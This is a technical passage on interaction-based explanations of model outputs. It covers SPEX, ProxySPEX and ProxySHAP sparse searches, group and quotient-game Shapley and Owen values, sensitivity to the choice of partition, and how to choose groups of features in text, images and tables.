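As evidence that real models are sparse enough, Kang and colleagues computed complete Möbius transforms for three models with about 20 features each. One model diagnosed breast cancer, one version of BERT scored sentiment, and another version answered multiple-choice questions. For each model, a few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients reproduced the output almost perfectly, though a few thousand is still far too many for a person to read.

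### How SPEX identifies a coefficient

Noise overwhelmed the Möbius method on real models, so the same group rebuilt the search around Fourier coefficients as SPEX (Spectral Explainer). Like the Möbius method, SPEX uses bins and peeling, but it identifies interactions by changes of sign.

Suppose a game with four players has two nonzero Fourier coefficients, 3 for {1,4} and 1 for {2}. We evaluate the model twice, once with every player masked and once with only players 1 and 3 visible. Half the sum of the two outputs collects the coefficients of all sets that contain an even number of these two visible players, and half the difference collects the rest. Since {2} contains neither player and {1,4} contains one, the coefficient of {2} goes into the half-sum and that of {1,4} into the half-difference.

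Next, we switch the state of one player in both masks and measure again. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains that player.

| Player switched | Visible players in the two masks | Half-sum | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ and {1,3} | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | {1} and {3} | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | {2} and {1,2,3} | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | {3} and {1} | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | {4} and {1,3,4} | 1 | −3 |

The half-difference changes sign for players 1 and 4, and the half-sum only for player 2, so the two sets are {1, 4} and {2}. The first row gives their coefficients. If both coefficients had fallen in the same bin, the bin's value would have changed in size as well as sign, which would have revealed the collision.

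On a real input, SPEX draws eight random groups of players and combines them into 256 masks. This produces 256 bins, one for each pattern of even and odd overlaps with the eight groups. SPEX repeats this with two more random draws, for 768 bins in total, so coefficients that share a bin in one draw will probably fall in different bins in another.

In each round, SPEX switches a set of players taken from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code in digital communications. The round shows whether an interaction has an odd number of members in the switched set. For 1,000 players, 55 rounds are enough, whereas switching one player at a time would take 1,000. These rounds and the unswitched round use 768 evaluations each, which makes 768 × 56 = 43,008 in total. For 50 players the total is 27,648, so an input twenty times as long needs only 56% more evaluations.

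Every bin also contains many small coefficients, which can make a sign come out wrong. The decoder initially assumes that the interaction is empty and treats each member of the true set and each wrong sign as an error to correct. With the setting in the experiments, it can correct up to five errors, so it can recover an interaction of three players despite two wrong signs, but one of five players only if every sign is right. A second decoder tries to recover more by reversing the least certain signs. SPEX accepts a result only if the set belongs in that bin and its sign pattern closely matches the data, and then subtracts the coefficient from all three draws.

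This also means that SPEX finds sets of at most five players at this setting, so it does not really search interactions of any order. But raising the limit takes much less extra computation than in a regression, because doubling it only roughly doubles the number of evaluations.

### Tests on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three text data sets. Sentiment consists of 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, scored by DistilBERT. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the players are sentences. DROP's questions involve counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, and the players are words. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the HotpotQA and DROP questions.

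The next table gives the average faithfulness (R²) on 10,000 random masks per input. The single-feature column gives the better score from LIME or Banzhaf values. The pair and triple columns give scores for Faith-Banzhaf fits of orders 2 and 3.

| Data | Players | SPEX | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – |
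| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | – |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of about 20% over single-feature methods. The gain ranges from 9% to 70% across the groups of longer inputs, on which they ran no order-limited index. The best evidence for sparsity comes from the longest reviews, where an average of 82 Fourier coefficients predicted the output better than a linear fit with one coefficient for each of more than a thousand words. Those coefficients still left 29% of the variance unexplained.

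The comparison with low-order cuts is closer. On HotpotQA, the triples did better than SPEX at 16 to 31 sentences, and the pairs did slightly better at 32 to 63. For the shortest inputs, the results are weak evidence about the search, since SPEX's budget is larger than the number of coalitions for up to 14 players.

The pair column has missing entries because the pairwise regression was too slow in the software used. For an input of 127 sentences, SPEX used 31,488 evaluations, which would have been enough to fit the 8,129 unknowns at order 2. The table therefore shows that SPEX beats methods without interactions at these lengths, but not that it beats a pairwise fit.

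In an appendix, Kang and colleagues recommend listing all candidate interactions and fitting a sparse regression directly when the input is short and the expected order is low. In their experience, such a regression on Fourier terms is usually more faithful than the standard fits of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap scores. They expect a more refined version of SPEX to choose between the direct fit and the full search.

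HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. At every budget tested, the ten strongest interactions from SPEX contained a higher share of labelled sentences than those from third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

### The altered trolley problem

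SPEX can also suggest why a model gives a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track. The reader hasn't stretched and might strain themselves by pulling the lever. The model has to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most negative Shapley values. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction between these two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, where these words appear together and pulling the lever saves lives. The text's 47 words form 178,365 sets of four, so a regression on all these sets would have been impractical.

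The explanation is plausible, but they report no test of it, such as rewording the puzzle to avoid those four words. They did run this kind of test on a small Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, which was surprising because the strain is a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is consistent with the negative scores.

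### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

The theory behind the Möbius method assumes that large interactions are scattered at random. Kang and colleagues noted that any relation between their positions would make the search easier, because finding one would give information about the others. ProxySPEX uses such a relation. According to Butler and colleagues, when a high-order interaction has a large coefficient, subsets of its features usually have large coefficients too.

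To measure this, they take a list of the largest Fourier coefficients of a function. For each set in the list, they remove one member at a time and calculate how often the remaining set is also in the list. They then average these scores over all the sets. If the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three sets score 1. The set {1,3} scores 1/2 because {1} is in the list and {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. On 20 samples from film reviews and image captions, this average was consistently above 80%.

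The measure is fairly lenient. A list with the empty set, 100 single words and 50 pairs would score 83% even if only one word from each pair were also listed on its own. A stricter measure in the same paper requires every subset to be present. Its values are lower and fall as the list grows, although Butler and colleagues still find them high. All of these values describe surrogates that SPEX had fitted until R² exceeded 0.9, so they show little about models that SPEX cannot fit well.

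A model can also have a hierarchy of Fourier coefficients without building large effects from small ones. A pure four-way AND has no effect until all four features are visible, yet it gets a perfect score for hierarchy because its Fourier coefficients are equally large for all 16 subsets. The measure does show that single features and small sets provide clues to the larger ones, and a search algorithm needs those clues.

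Gradient-boosted trees can follow these clues. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, and boosting adds many trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Evaluate the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask, and choose their depth, number and learning rate by cross-validation.
3. Extract the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
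4. Fit the coefficients of the remaining sets again on the original evaluations, if cross-validation shows an improvement.

The extraction in step 3 is exact and works upwards from the leaves, each of which is a constant. Suppose a node splits on player i. Let A be the function on the side where i is masked and B the function on the side where i is visible. For every set S without i, the node's coefficients are

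$$F(S) = \frac{F_A(S)+F_B(S)}{2}, \qquad F(S\cup\{i\}) = \frac{F_A(S)-F_B(S)}{2}.$$

For an AND of two players, the tree splits on player 1 and then, if player 1 is visible, on player 2. The lower node has coefficients of 1/2 for ∅ and −1/2 for {2}. The top node then has coefficients of 1/4 for ∅ and {1,2} and −1/4 for {1} and {2}, which is correct.

The trees can have very many nonzero coefficients, but about 200 were enough to match the full surrogate's faithfulness on film reviews and captioned images. On these two tasks, ProxySPEX needed roughly a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the larger image-and-text model CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

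Butler and colleagues compared SPEX and ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. They used budgets of 2 to 8 times n·log₂ n, which is about 5,000 to 20,000 evaluations for a review of 300 words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and its lead grew with the budget. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. Even at the largest budget, film reviews were the only inputs for which removing the features SPEX selected changed the output more than removing those LASSO selected.

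This seems to conflict with the *SPEX* paper, in which SPEX often beats linear models at small budgets too. The two papers use different baselines and partly different inputs, which may explain some of the conflict. In any case, a user with a few thousand evaluations has good reason to try a sparse linear fit before SPEX.

ProxySPEX also works in cases where there are too many pairs to fit them all. In one case, the players were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and each evaluation used a model trained on half of them. The images form about 1.25 billion pairs, but there were only 300,000 trained models. ProxySPEX still found pairs of near-duplicates in which one image added little when the other was already included, and images from different classes that together helped to classify a test image.

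### ProxySHAP: exact tree scores and a correction

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its trees. Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP in May 2026. It also fits trees to the evaluations, but it computes the chosen index directly from the leaves and can then correct for the trees' errors.

A mask reaches a leaf only if certain players are visible and certain others are masked. Let R be the players that must be visible and L those that must be masked. If the leaf's value is c, it contributes to the Shapley interaction of a set S only if S lies within L and R together. The contribution is

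$$c\,\frac{(-1)^{|S\cap L|}}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}}, \qquad a=|R\setminus S|,\quad b=|L\setminus S|.$$

Suppose a leaf has the value 1 and requires players 1 and 2 to be visible and player 3 to be masked. It contributes 1/2 to the pair {1,2}, whose joint effect is 1 when player 3 is masked and 0 otherwise. It contributes −1/2 to {1,3}, because unmasking player 3 cancels the effect of player 1 if player 2 is visible. Summing the contributions of all leaves in all trees gives the surrogate's exact score. Similar formulas cover Banzhaf, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and several other indices. For deep trees, this is much faster than extracting Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4^d with the depth d.

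These indices are linear, so the score of v is the score of the surrogate plus the score of the residual, v minus the surrogate. ProxySHAP corrects the surrogate's score by adding an estimate of the residual's score, computed from the same evaluations with the estimator that reuses each evaluation for every interaction. If the sample includes every coalition, the result is exact, however poor the trees are.

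With fewer evaluations, the correction replaces the trees' bias with sampling noise. For order k ≥ 2, that estimator's bound on the variance of this noise is n^(k−1) times the square of the largest residual, divided by the number of evaluations. For single features, the bound grows only as log n. The correction therefore almost always helps with Shapley values but can make interaction scores worse.

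Thies and colleagues advise using the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of evaluations is far above n^(k−1). With 100 players, that means far more than 10,000 evaluations for triples. For pairs, n^(k−1) is only 100, but the rule is harder to satisfy than this suggests: in their experiments, the correction helped in medium-sized games only at budgets above 10,000. The bound also assumes that the surrogate does not depend on the sampled coalitions, whereas ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the surrogate and to correct it.

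In tests on 54 data sets of tables, images, text, graphs, image–text pairs and synthetic games, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for Shapley interactions, often by orders of magnitude. In a test with CLIP and 60 to 72 players, ProxySHAP without its correction gave better explanations than both ProxySPEX and a regression on pairs. The correction took about ten times as long and brought no improvement.

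These results support the method more strongly for tables than for long texts. Measuring the error requires the true scores, which Thies and colleagues computed exhaustively only for games of up to 25 players. For larger tables, they relied on tree-based models, which may favour a tree surrogate. They acknowledge this risk and report that the advantage remains on other models, including image and language models, but their games for film reviews have only 14 players. A simple linear surrogate with interaction terms was sometimes more accurate than the trees, so low-order truncation can still be the better choice for the same input.

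### When the sparse search fails

Trees rely on lower-order effects to find higher-order interactions. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten parity terms, each on five randomly chosen players, with no lower-order terms. The function is very sparse, but boosted trees learned it poorly. The first four splits on the players of a five-way parity function don't help, because the average output is the same on both sides of each split. Only the fifth separates the outputs. Truncating at pairwise interactions also fails on this function. SPEX is better suited to it, since ten coefficients of order 5 are easy to separate in 768 bins.

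Functions with many coefficients of similar size cause the opposite problem. If 100 such coefficients fall at random into SPEX's bins, each has a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three draws. With 1,000 coefficients, the chance is 6%, so peeling can hardly start. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail without sparsity. The HotpotQA results may show a mild form of this problem, since the fit with all triples did better there than SPEX's list of about 96 coefficients.

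Whether a function is sparse depends on how we write it. A ten-way AND has only one nonzero coefficient in Möbius form, but most of its 1,024 Fourier coefficients are above order 4, so both SPEX and truncation to pairwise interactions fail on it. A tree can represent it with eleven leaves, but a small random sample may contain no example where the AND is true.

A surrogate's high R² alone doesn't guarantee that a particular interaction is real. At an R² of 0.9, the squared errors of the Fourier coefficients sum to 10% of the variance of v. In the worst case, all of this error falls on one coefficient, which is then off by 0.32 standard deviations of the output. Converting the coefficient to a Banzhaf interaction multiplies its error by 4 for a pair of features and by 16 for a set of four, so these scores could be off by 1.3 and 5 standard deviations. Usually, the error is spread over many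 coefficients.

One can check larger sets, as well as pairs, with relatively few evaluations by measuring their joint effect in a few contexts. Four words take 16 evaluations per context, compared with the tens of thousands that SPEX uses to find the words. For the trolley problem, one could mask each of the 16 subsets of the four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever") and leave the rest of the text intact.

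ProxySPEX makes it easier than SPEX does to choose between a low-order truncation and a sparse search. It uses ordinary random masks, so the same evaluations can also be used to fit a sparse linear model and, on shorter inputs, a model with all pairs. We can then compare these surrogates on held-out evaluations, just as we can compare orders. If the pairwise model does as well as ProxySPEX's trees, larger interactions probably add little under random masking, and the pair scores are easier to read.

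## Treating a group of features as one player

Truncation and sparse search limit the interactions but keep every feature as a separate player, whereas grouping reduces the number of players. If the players are 20 passages rather than 1,000 words, about a million evaluations determine every interaction between passages. Each interaction between words then counts towards a score for one or more passages, and a simple formula identifies that score.

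### The quotient game

A partition puts every feature into exactly one group. The quotient game treats each group as one player. For a set A of groups, its value is the model's output with all features of those groups visible and all other features masked:

$$v^{\mathcal P}(A) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{G\in A} G\Bigr).$$

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) use this definition for credit models and other tabular data in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. The quotient game is the original v restricted to the 2^q coalitions that keep each of the q groups whole.

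To find the interactions between groups, we sort the original interactions by the groups they touch. A feature set T touches a group if it contains at least one of the group's members. Let τ(T) be the set of groups that T touches. T lies inside the union of the groups in A exactly when τ(T) is a subset of A, so

$$v^{\mathcal P}(A) = \sum_{\tau(T)\subseteq A} m(T) = \sum_{B\subseteq A}\Bigl(\sum_{\tau(T)=B} m(T)\Bigr).$$

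Only one set of coefficients can rebuild a game in this way, so the sums in brackets are the Möbius coefficients of the quotient game:

$$m^{\mathcal P}(B) = \sum_{\tau(T)=B} m(T).$$

In the four-feature example, where m({1}) = 4, m({1,2}) = −2 and m({1,2,3,4}) = 12, let features 1 and 2 form one group and features 3 and 4 another.

| Set of groups | Interactions that touch exactly these groups | Coefficient |
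|---|---|---|
| {1,2} alone | {1} and {1,2} | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| {3,4} alone | none | 0 |
| both groups | {1,2,3,4} | 12 |

These three numbers take four evaluations (0, 2, 0 and 14), whereas the full list of feature interactions takes sixteen. The −2 interaction between features 1 and 2 is included in their group's score of 2, so a reader of the grouped explanation cannot tell that the two features weaken each other, or that feature 2 matters at all.

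An interaction never spans more groups than it has members, so grouping can lower its order but never raise it. The four-way interaction is now a pair, so truncating at order 2 loses nothing, whereas the same truncation on single features dropped or redistributed its value of 12. This always happens with two groups, because no interaction between them can exceed order 2, but larger inputs can benefit too. Suppose a document has 60 sentences in 12 sections, and its only large interaction joins nine sentences from two of the sections. A pairwise explanation of the sections captures that interaction exactly and has only 79 unknowns. Grouping also can't increase the number of nonzero coefficients, so a sparse function stays sparse.

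The explanation is exact only for masks that keep the groups whole. In the example, it gives no prediction for the coalition {1,3,4}. The joint score of 12 also doesn't show how many features interact, because a single interaction of 12 between features 1 and 3 would produce the same score. Interactions can also cancel. If feature 3 had an interaction of +5 with feature 1 and −5 with feature 2, the groups {1,2} and {3} would appear not to interact.

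Similarly, the Fourier coefficient of a set of groups is the sum of the coefficients of all feature sets that have an odd number of members in exactly those groups. One can therefore compute group scores for any partition from a feature-level surrogate, such as the one that ProxySPEX fits, without running the model again. These scores may be poor, however, because a surrogate can fit random feature masks well and still be wrong on the few masks that keep or remove each group as a whole. For 20 features in five groups of four, only 32 of the 1,048,576 masks do this.

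### Two scores for the same group

The group Shapley value is the Shapley value of a group in the quotient game. Each interaction gives an equal share to every group it touches:

$$\mathrm{SV}^{\mathcal P}(G) = \sum_{T\cap G\neq\emptyset}\frac{m(T)}{|\tau(T)|}.$$

Many people instead compute the Shapley values of the single features and add them up within each group. An interaction then contributes to a group in proportion to the number of members it has there:

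$$\sum_{i\in G}\mathrm{SV}(i) = \sum_{T}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\,m(T).$$

| Partition of the four features | Group Shapley values | Summed Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 |
| {1,2,3} and {4} | 8 and 6 | 11 and 3 |

Both partitions have the same quotient game, with coefficients 2, 0 and 12, so their group Shapley values agree. The summed Shapley values differ because they divide the 12 according to how many of the interacting features each group contains. When features 1, 2 and 3 form a group, it contains three of the interaction's four features, so the sum assigns it three quarters of the 12 and assigns feature 4 the rest. The group Shapley value divides the 12 equally between the group and feature 4.

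Random orders give the same numbers. If we unmask single features in random order, the output jumps by 12 when the last feature appears, and that feature belongs to {1,2,3} three times out of four. If we unmask whole groups instead, each of the two groups comes last half the time.

A group Shapley value measures a group's contribution when all its members are added or removed together. This suits decisions such as whether to keep a document in a prompt or keep paying for a data source. The summed value measures the members' total credit when each can be missing separately, so a group with many participating features tends to get more. The two values agree if no interaction crosses between groups, or if each crossing interaction has the same number of members in every group it touches, as in the first row of the table.

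Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, apply group Shapley values to economic models by treating blocks of parameters as players. Their motivating example compares China with the United States and has eight parameters under five headings, such as productivity and adjustment costs. Treating each heading as one player that switches from its Chinese to its American values reduces the number of simulations needed from 256 to 32. They note that, for a given partition, only the group Shapley value satisfies linearity, efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom. But those axioms apply to the groups, so symmetry can require equal credit for a group of one feature and a group of fifty.

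### Dividing a group's score among its members

The Owen value scores single features while respecting the groups. It divides each interaction equally among the groups it touches, and then divides each group's share equally among the members that take part:

$$\mathrm{Ow}(i) = \sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|\tau(T)|\cdot|T\cap G_i|},$$

where G_i is the group that contains feature i. For the partition into {1,2,3} and {4}, the four-way interaction gives 6 to each group. Feature 4 keeps its 6, and features 1, 2 and 3 get 2 each. Features 1 and 2 also share the −2, and feature 1 has its own 4, so the Owen values are 5, 1, 2 and 6. The ordinary Shapley values are 6, 2, 3 and 3.

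The usual definition starts from v. To score feature i, we consider only contexts in which every other group is entirely visible or entirely masked, while the members of i's own group may be visible in any combination:

$$\mathrm{Ow}(i) = \sum_{R}\sum_{T\subseteq G_i\setminus\{i\}} \frac{r!\,(q-r-1)!}{q!}\cdot\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\bigr].$$

Here R runs over the sets of other groups, Q_R is the union of the groups in R, s is the size of G_i, and r and t are the sizes of R and T. This is equivalent to unmasking the features in a random order that keeps the members of each group next to each other.

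The Banzhaf-Owen value uses the same contexts but weights them all equally, as if we flipped a coin for each other group and for each other member of the feature's own group. In Möbius form, the denominator becomes 2 to the power |τ(T)| + |T ∩ G_i| − 2. In the example, the Banzhaf-Owen values are 4.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 6, while the ordinary Banzhaf values are 4.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Only feature 4's value changes, because the other three features are now either all visible or all masked in its contexts, so it adds 12 in half of them.

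Under the Owen value, the scores within a group add up to the group's Shapley value (5 + 1 + 2 = 8). Miroshnikov and colleagues call the general version of this requirement the quotient game property. The Banzhaf-Owen value does not have this property, since its scores for features 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6.5, while the group's Banzhaf value in the quotient game is 8. A hybrid called the symmetric Banzhaf value satisfies the property by including each of the other groups with probability 1/2 and using Shapley weights within the feature's own group.

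The two-step Shapley value is an alternative that takes less computation. It computes the members' Shapley values with all other groups masked, then divides the rest of the group's score equally among the members. In the four-feature example it agrees with the Owen value, but it can give a nonzero score to a feature that never affects the output. If we add such a feature to the group {1,2,3} as a fifth feature, the Owen value gives it 0, while the two-step value gives it 1.5 and lowers the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 by 0.5 each.

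### What the scores cost

The next table counts the distinct coalitions for 20 features in five groups of four.

| Scores | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| All group scores and interactions | 32 |
| Two-step Shapley values of all features | 102 |
| Owen or Banzhaf-Owen values of all features | 1,152 |
| Ordinary Shapley or Banzhaf values | 1,048,576 |

Computing the Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values requires evaluating every coalition in which at most one group is partly visible. The number of these coalitions grows exponentially with both the number of groups and the size of the largest group. For 100 features in ten groups of ten, there are 5.2 million, compared with 1,024 for the group scores.

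Sampling can reduce this further. For tabular data, v often averages over many background rows, which supply the replacement values. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), the estimator for Owen-type values jointly samples a set of other groups, a subset of the feature's own group and one background row. It runs the model with and without the feature for each sample and averages the differences. With K samples, the error shrinks as 1/√K. Averaging every sampled coalition over K rows would take on the order of K² model runs to match that error.

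Some models can be explained without masked runs. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) derives formulas that compute Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values directly from the internal parameters of CatBoost models, whose trees apply the same split to every node at a given depth.

### Correlated features

Grouping also helps when features carry the same information. Suppose a table lists a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One model uses only the Celsius column, another uses only the Fahrenheit column, and they make the same prediction for every real row. In the marginal game, where v replaces masked columns without regard to the visible ones, each model's explanation credits the column that model uses. Retraining could switch the model from one column to the other, which would change the explanation without changing the prediction for any real row.

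The conditional game uses the correlation to fill in masked columns, so each temperature column gets half the credit in both models. This split is stable, but ten copies of the temperature would each get only a tenth of the credit, and all of them could rank below features that matter less. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe both problems. If the copies form one player, that player gets the full credit in either game and for either model.

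Their main result generalizes this example. If the groups are statistically independent of each other, the marginal and conditional quotient games are identical, because the visible groups carry no information about the masked ones. The group scores are then stable under small changes to the model. For Shapley weights, if the root mean square difference between two models' predictions over the data is 0.01, the root mean square difference between their scores for each group is at most 0.01. Marginal scores of single features have no such guarantee when the features are dependent.

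Adding up the scores of individual features doesn't achieve the same stability. Suppose a model multiplies features 2 and 3, feature 1 is an unused copy of feature 2, all features average zero, and feature 3 is independent of both copies. At an input where all three equal 1, the marginal game gives the two copies a combined score of 1/2 and feature 3 a score of 1/2. According to the formulas that Miroshnikov and colleagues derive for this model, the conditional game gives the copies 1/3 and feature 3 2/3. If the copies are treated as one player, both games give equal scores to that player and feature 3.

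The Owen value has this stability only for the group totals. Within the temperature group, the marginal version still assigns the whole total to Celsius for one model and to Fahrenheit for the other. A stable ranking of correlated features within a group therefore needs a different justification.

A second advantage of grouping is that the model receives more realistic inputs. A mask that splits the two temperature columns can produce a row with 30 °C and 50 °F, which contradict each other, and the model's output on such a row is poor evidence of its normal behaviour. When the groups are independent, a row that combines some groups from one case with the remaining groups from another has the same distribution as real data. Real groups are at best weakly dependent, so both advantages are approximate in practice. The theorem is of little use for text, where paragraphs depend on each other.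 The reason to mask whole passages of text is that removing one usually leaves something that still reads like a prompt, which is not true of removing half the words.

### When the same data has two encodings

In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) make a related argument about how people record data. A lender can use one column to count payments up to three months late and another to count those more than three months late. It can instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both versions contain the same information.

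In their counterexample, an applicant has 40 payments more than three months late, no shorter delays, and an income of 20. A logistic model's output rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as soon as either the 40 late payments or the income is visible. In the first encoding, the long delays and the income each get a Shapley value of about 1/2, and the short delays get 0. The second encoding replaces the number of short delays with the total number of late payments, which is also 40. Any one of the three columns then brings the output close to 1, so each gets about 1/3, and the late-payment columns together get 2/3 of the credit instead of 1/2. This encoding also creates masks with no late payments in total but 40 that are more than three months late.

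The group Shapley value of the late-payment columns is about 1/2 in both encodings. Chen and colleagues prove that a group's Shapley value stays the same under any invertible re-encoding within the group, because the quotient game uses either all of the group's information or none of it.

### The partition moves credit

One objection to grouping is that the scores depend on the partition the analyst chooses. The next table shows the Owen values of the four features under different partitions.

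| Partition | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| {1}, {2,3,4} | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The model and the value function are the same in every row. Features 3 and 4 play identical roles in the game, but when feature 4 has a group to itself, it gets three times as much as feature 3. This violates symmetry between features, and *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lists symmetry as an axiom that the Owen value fails. Splitting a group can also raise its total. Features 3 and 4 together get 6 as one group and 8 as two.

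The effect grows with the size of the interaction. In a pure interaction among 100 words, each word has a Shapley value of 1/100 of the total. An analyst can raise one word's Owen value to 1/2 of the total by putting the other 99 in a single group, or lower it to 1/2,550 by putting the word in a group of 50 and leaving the other 50 words separate. Anyone who tries several partitions and reports the most convenient one can therefore make almost any participating word look important or negligible.

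Naudot and colleagues conclude that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because each partition defines a different game. They ask analysts to state how they chose the groups and what they want to learn from the scores. Fixing the partition before computing any scores would also help.

Ungrouped scores depend on a choice of partition too, because treating each column or token as a player is itself a partition, often one that just reflects how someone stored the data. In the lending example, changing the columns would move a sixth of the credit even if the analyst never formed a group. It is better to ask whether the groups match something that can really be present or absent as a unit.

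Two measurements avoid most of the problem because they depend only on the group G being measured, not on how the analyst divides the other features. The first is the drop in output when G is masked and everything else stays visible. For feature 4 in the example, this drop is 12 in every row of the table. The second is the output with only G visible. Neither measurement adds up to the full output across groups, but each takes a single masked evaluation, and together they show whether a group's score depends mainly on which other features are visible.

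### Deriving the groups from the function

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, try to remove the analyst's choice by deriving the groups from the model. They put features that interact into the same group, so that no interaction crosses between groups. Two sets X and Y count as interacting if

$$|v(X\cup Y)-v(X)-v(Y)+v(\emptyset)| > \varepsilon.$$

The search adapts an algorithm from numerical optimization:

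1. Take one feature and test it against all the remaining features as a block.
2. If they interact, split the block in half and test each half. Continue until single features remain, and add those that interact to the group.
3. Repeat with the enlarged group until nothing more joins it, then start a new group with one of the features left over.

This takes on the order of n log n steps for n features. With no interactions between groups, each group's Shapley value is v(G) − v(∅), so scoring takes one evaluation per group. For f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, ordinary Shapley values give 1 to each feature, while Shapley Sets gives 1 to feature 1 and 2 to the group {2,3}. Sivill and Flach prefer the grouped result because removing either feature 2 or feature 3 lowers the output by 2.

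The method assumes that the model is a sum of functions that share no features. If it isn't, all the features end up in one group, as Sivill and Flach acknowledge for f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, and the explanation is a single number. The same happens if feature 1 interacts with 2, 2 with 3, and so on, even though each interaction involves only two features. In a language model, where most words probably interact at least weakly with some others, the result would depend heavily on the threshold ε.

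The search can also miss large interactions. In the four-feature example, it starts with feature 1 and correctly adds feature 2. The 12 appears only when all four features are visible, so the group {1,2} interacts with the block {3,4} but not with feature 3 or feature 4 alone. The search therefore adds neither, and the final groups are {1,2}, {3} and {4}, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. For tables, Sivill and Flach draw both the input and its replacement values at random from the data during the search, which can expose such an interaction through its smaller parts. Text with a single fixed placeholder lacks this variation.

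Their experiments give only limited support for the scores. On three invented functions of seven features, Shapley Sets had no error and Shapley values had average errors of 0.34 to 1.14. But the test treats a group's whole value as the correct score for each of its members, so any method that divides that value among the members must show some error. On housing data, removing the top-ranked item brought the prediction closer to the baseline with Shapley Sets than with KernelSHAP (0.020 away, compared with 0.046). But that item could be a whole set of features for Shapley Sets and was always a single feature for KernelSHAP.

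A more informative test compares the sum of the scores with the prediction, since the sum is correct only if no interaction crosses between groups. On diabetes data, the gap averaged 0.021 (standard deviation 0.099) for Shapley Sets with marginal averaging and 0.004 for KernelSHAP. Sivill and Flach attribute the large variation mostly to the choice of ε. The test would also reveal the missed interaction in the four-feature example, where the group scores add up to 2 and the output is 14.

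## Choosing groups in text, images and tables

Most people choose groups before running the model, based on the form of the data, such as the sentences of a text, the patches of an image or the related columns of a table. The choice determines which interactions stay hidden inside a group and what input the model receives when the group is masked. A good grouping hides interactions that nobody needs to see and produces masked inputs that could plausibly occur in use.

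| Players | Hidden interactions | What a mask leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Words instead of tokens | between fragments of a word | text with gaps, often ungrammatical |
| Sentences | between words of a sentence, such as negation | whole sentences, some with a missing reference |
| Retrieved documents | between facts in one document | a normal prompt with fewer documents |
| Square patches | between details within a patch | a picture with blank squares that cut through objects |
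| Superpixels | within a region of similar colour | a picture with blank shapes that may still outline an object |
| Clusters of correlated columns | between columns of a cluster | a row whose related values agree |
| Rejoined one-hot columns | between categories of one variable | a row with exactly one category |

### Text

Language models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. Merging tokens into words loses little information, because few users need the interaction between "un" and "happy", but merging words into sentences loses more. In the earlier invented example, if "never" and "fails" form one player, that player's score is +0.4, and the explanation no longer shows that the score comes from negation.

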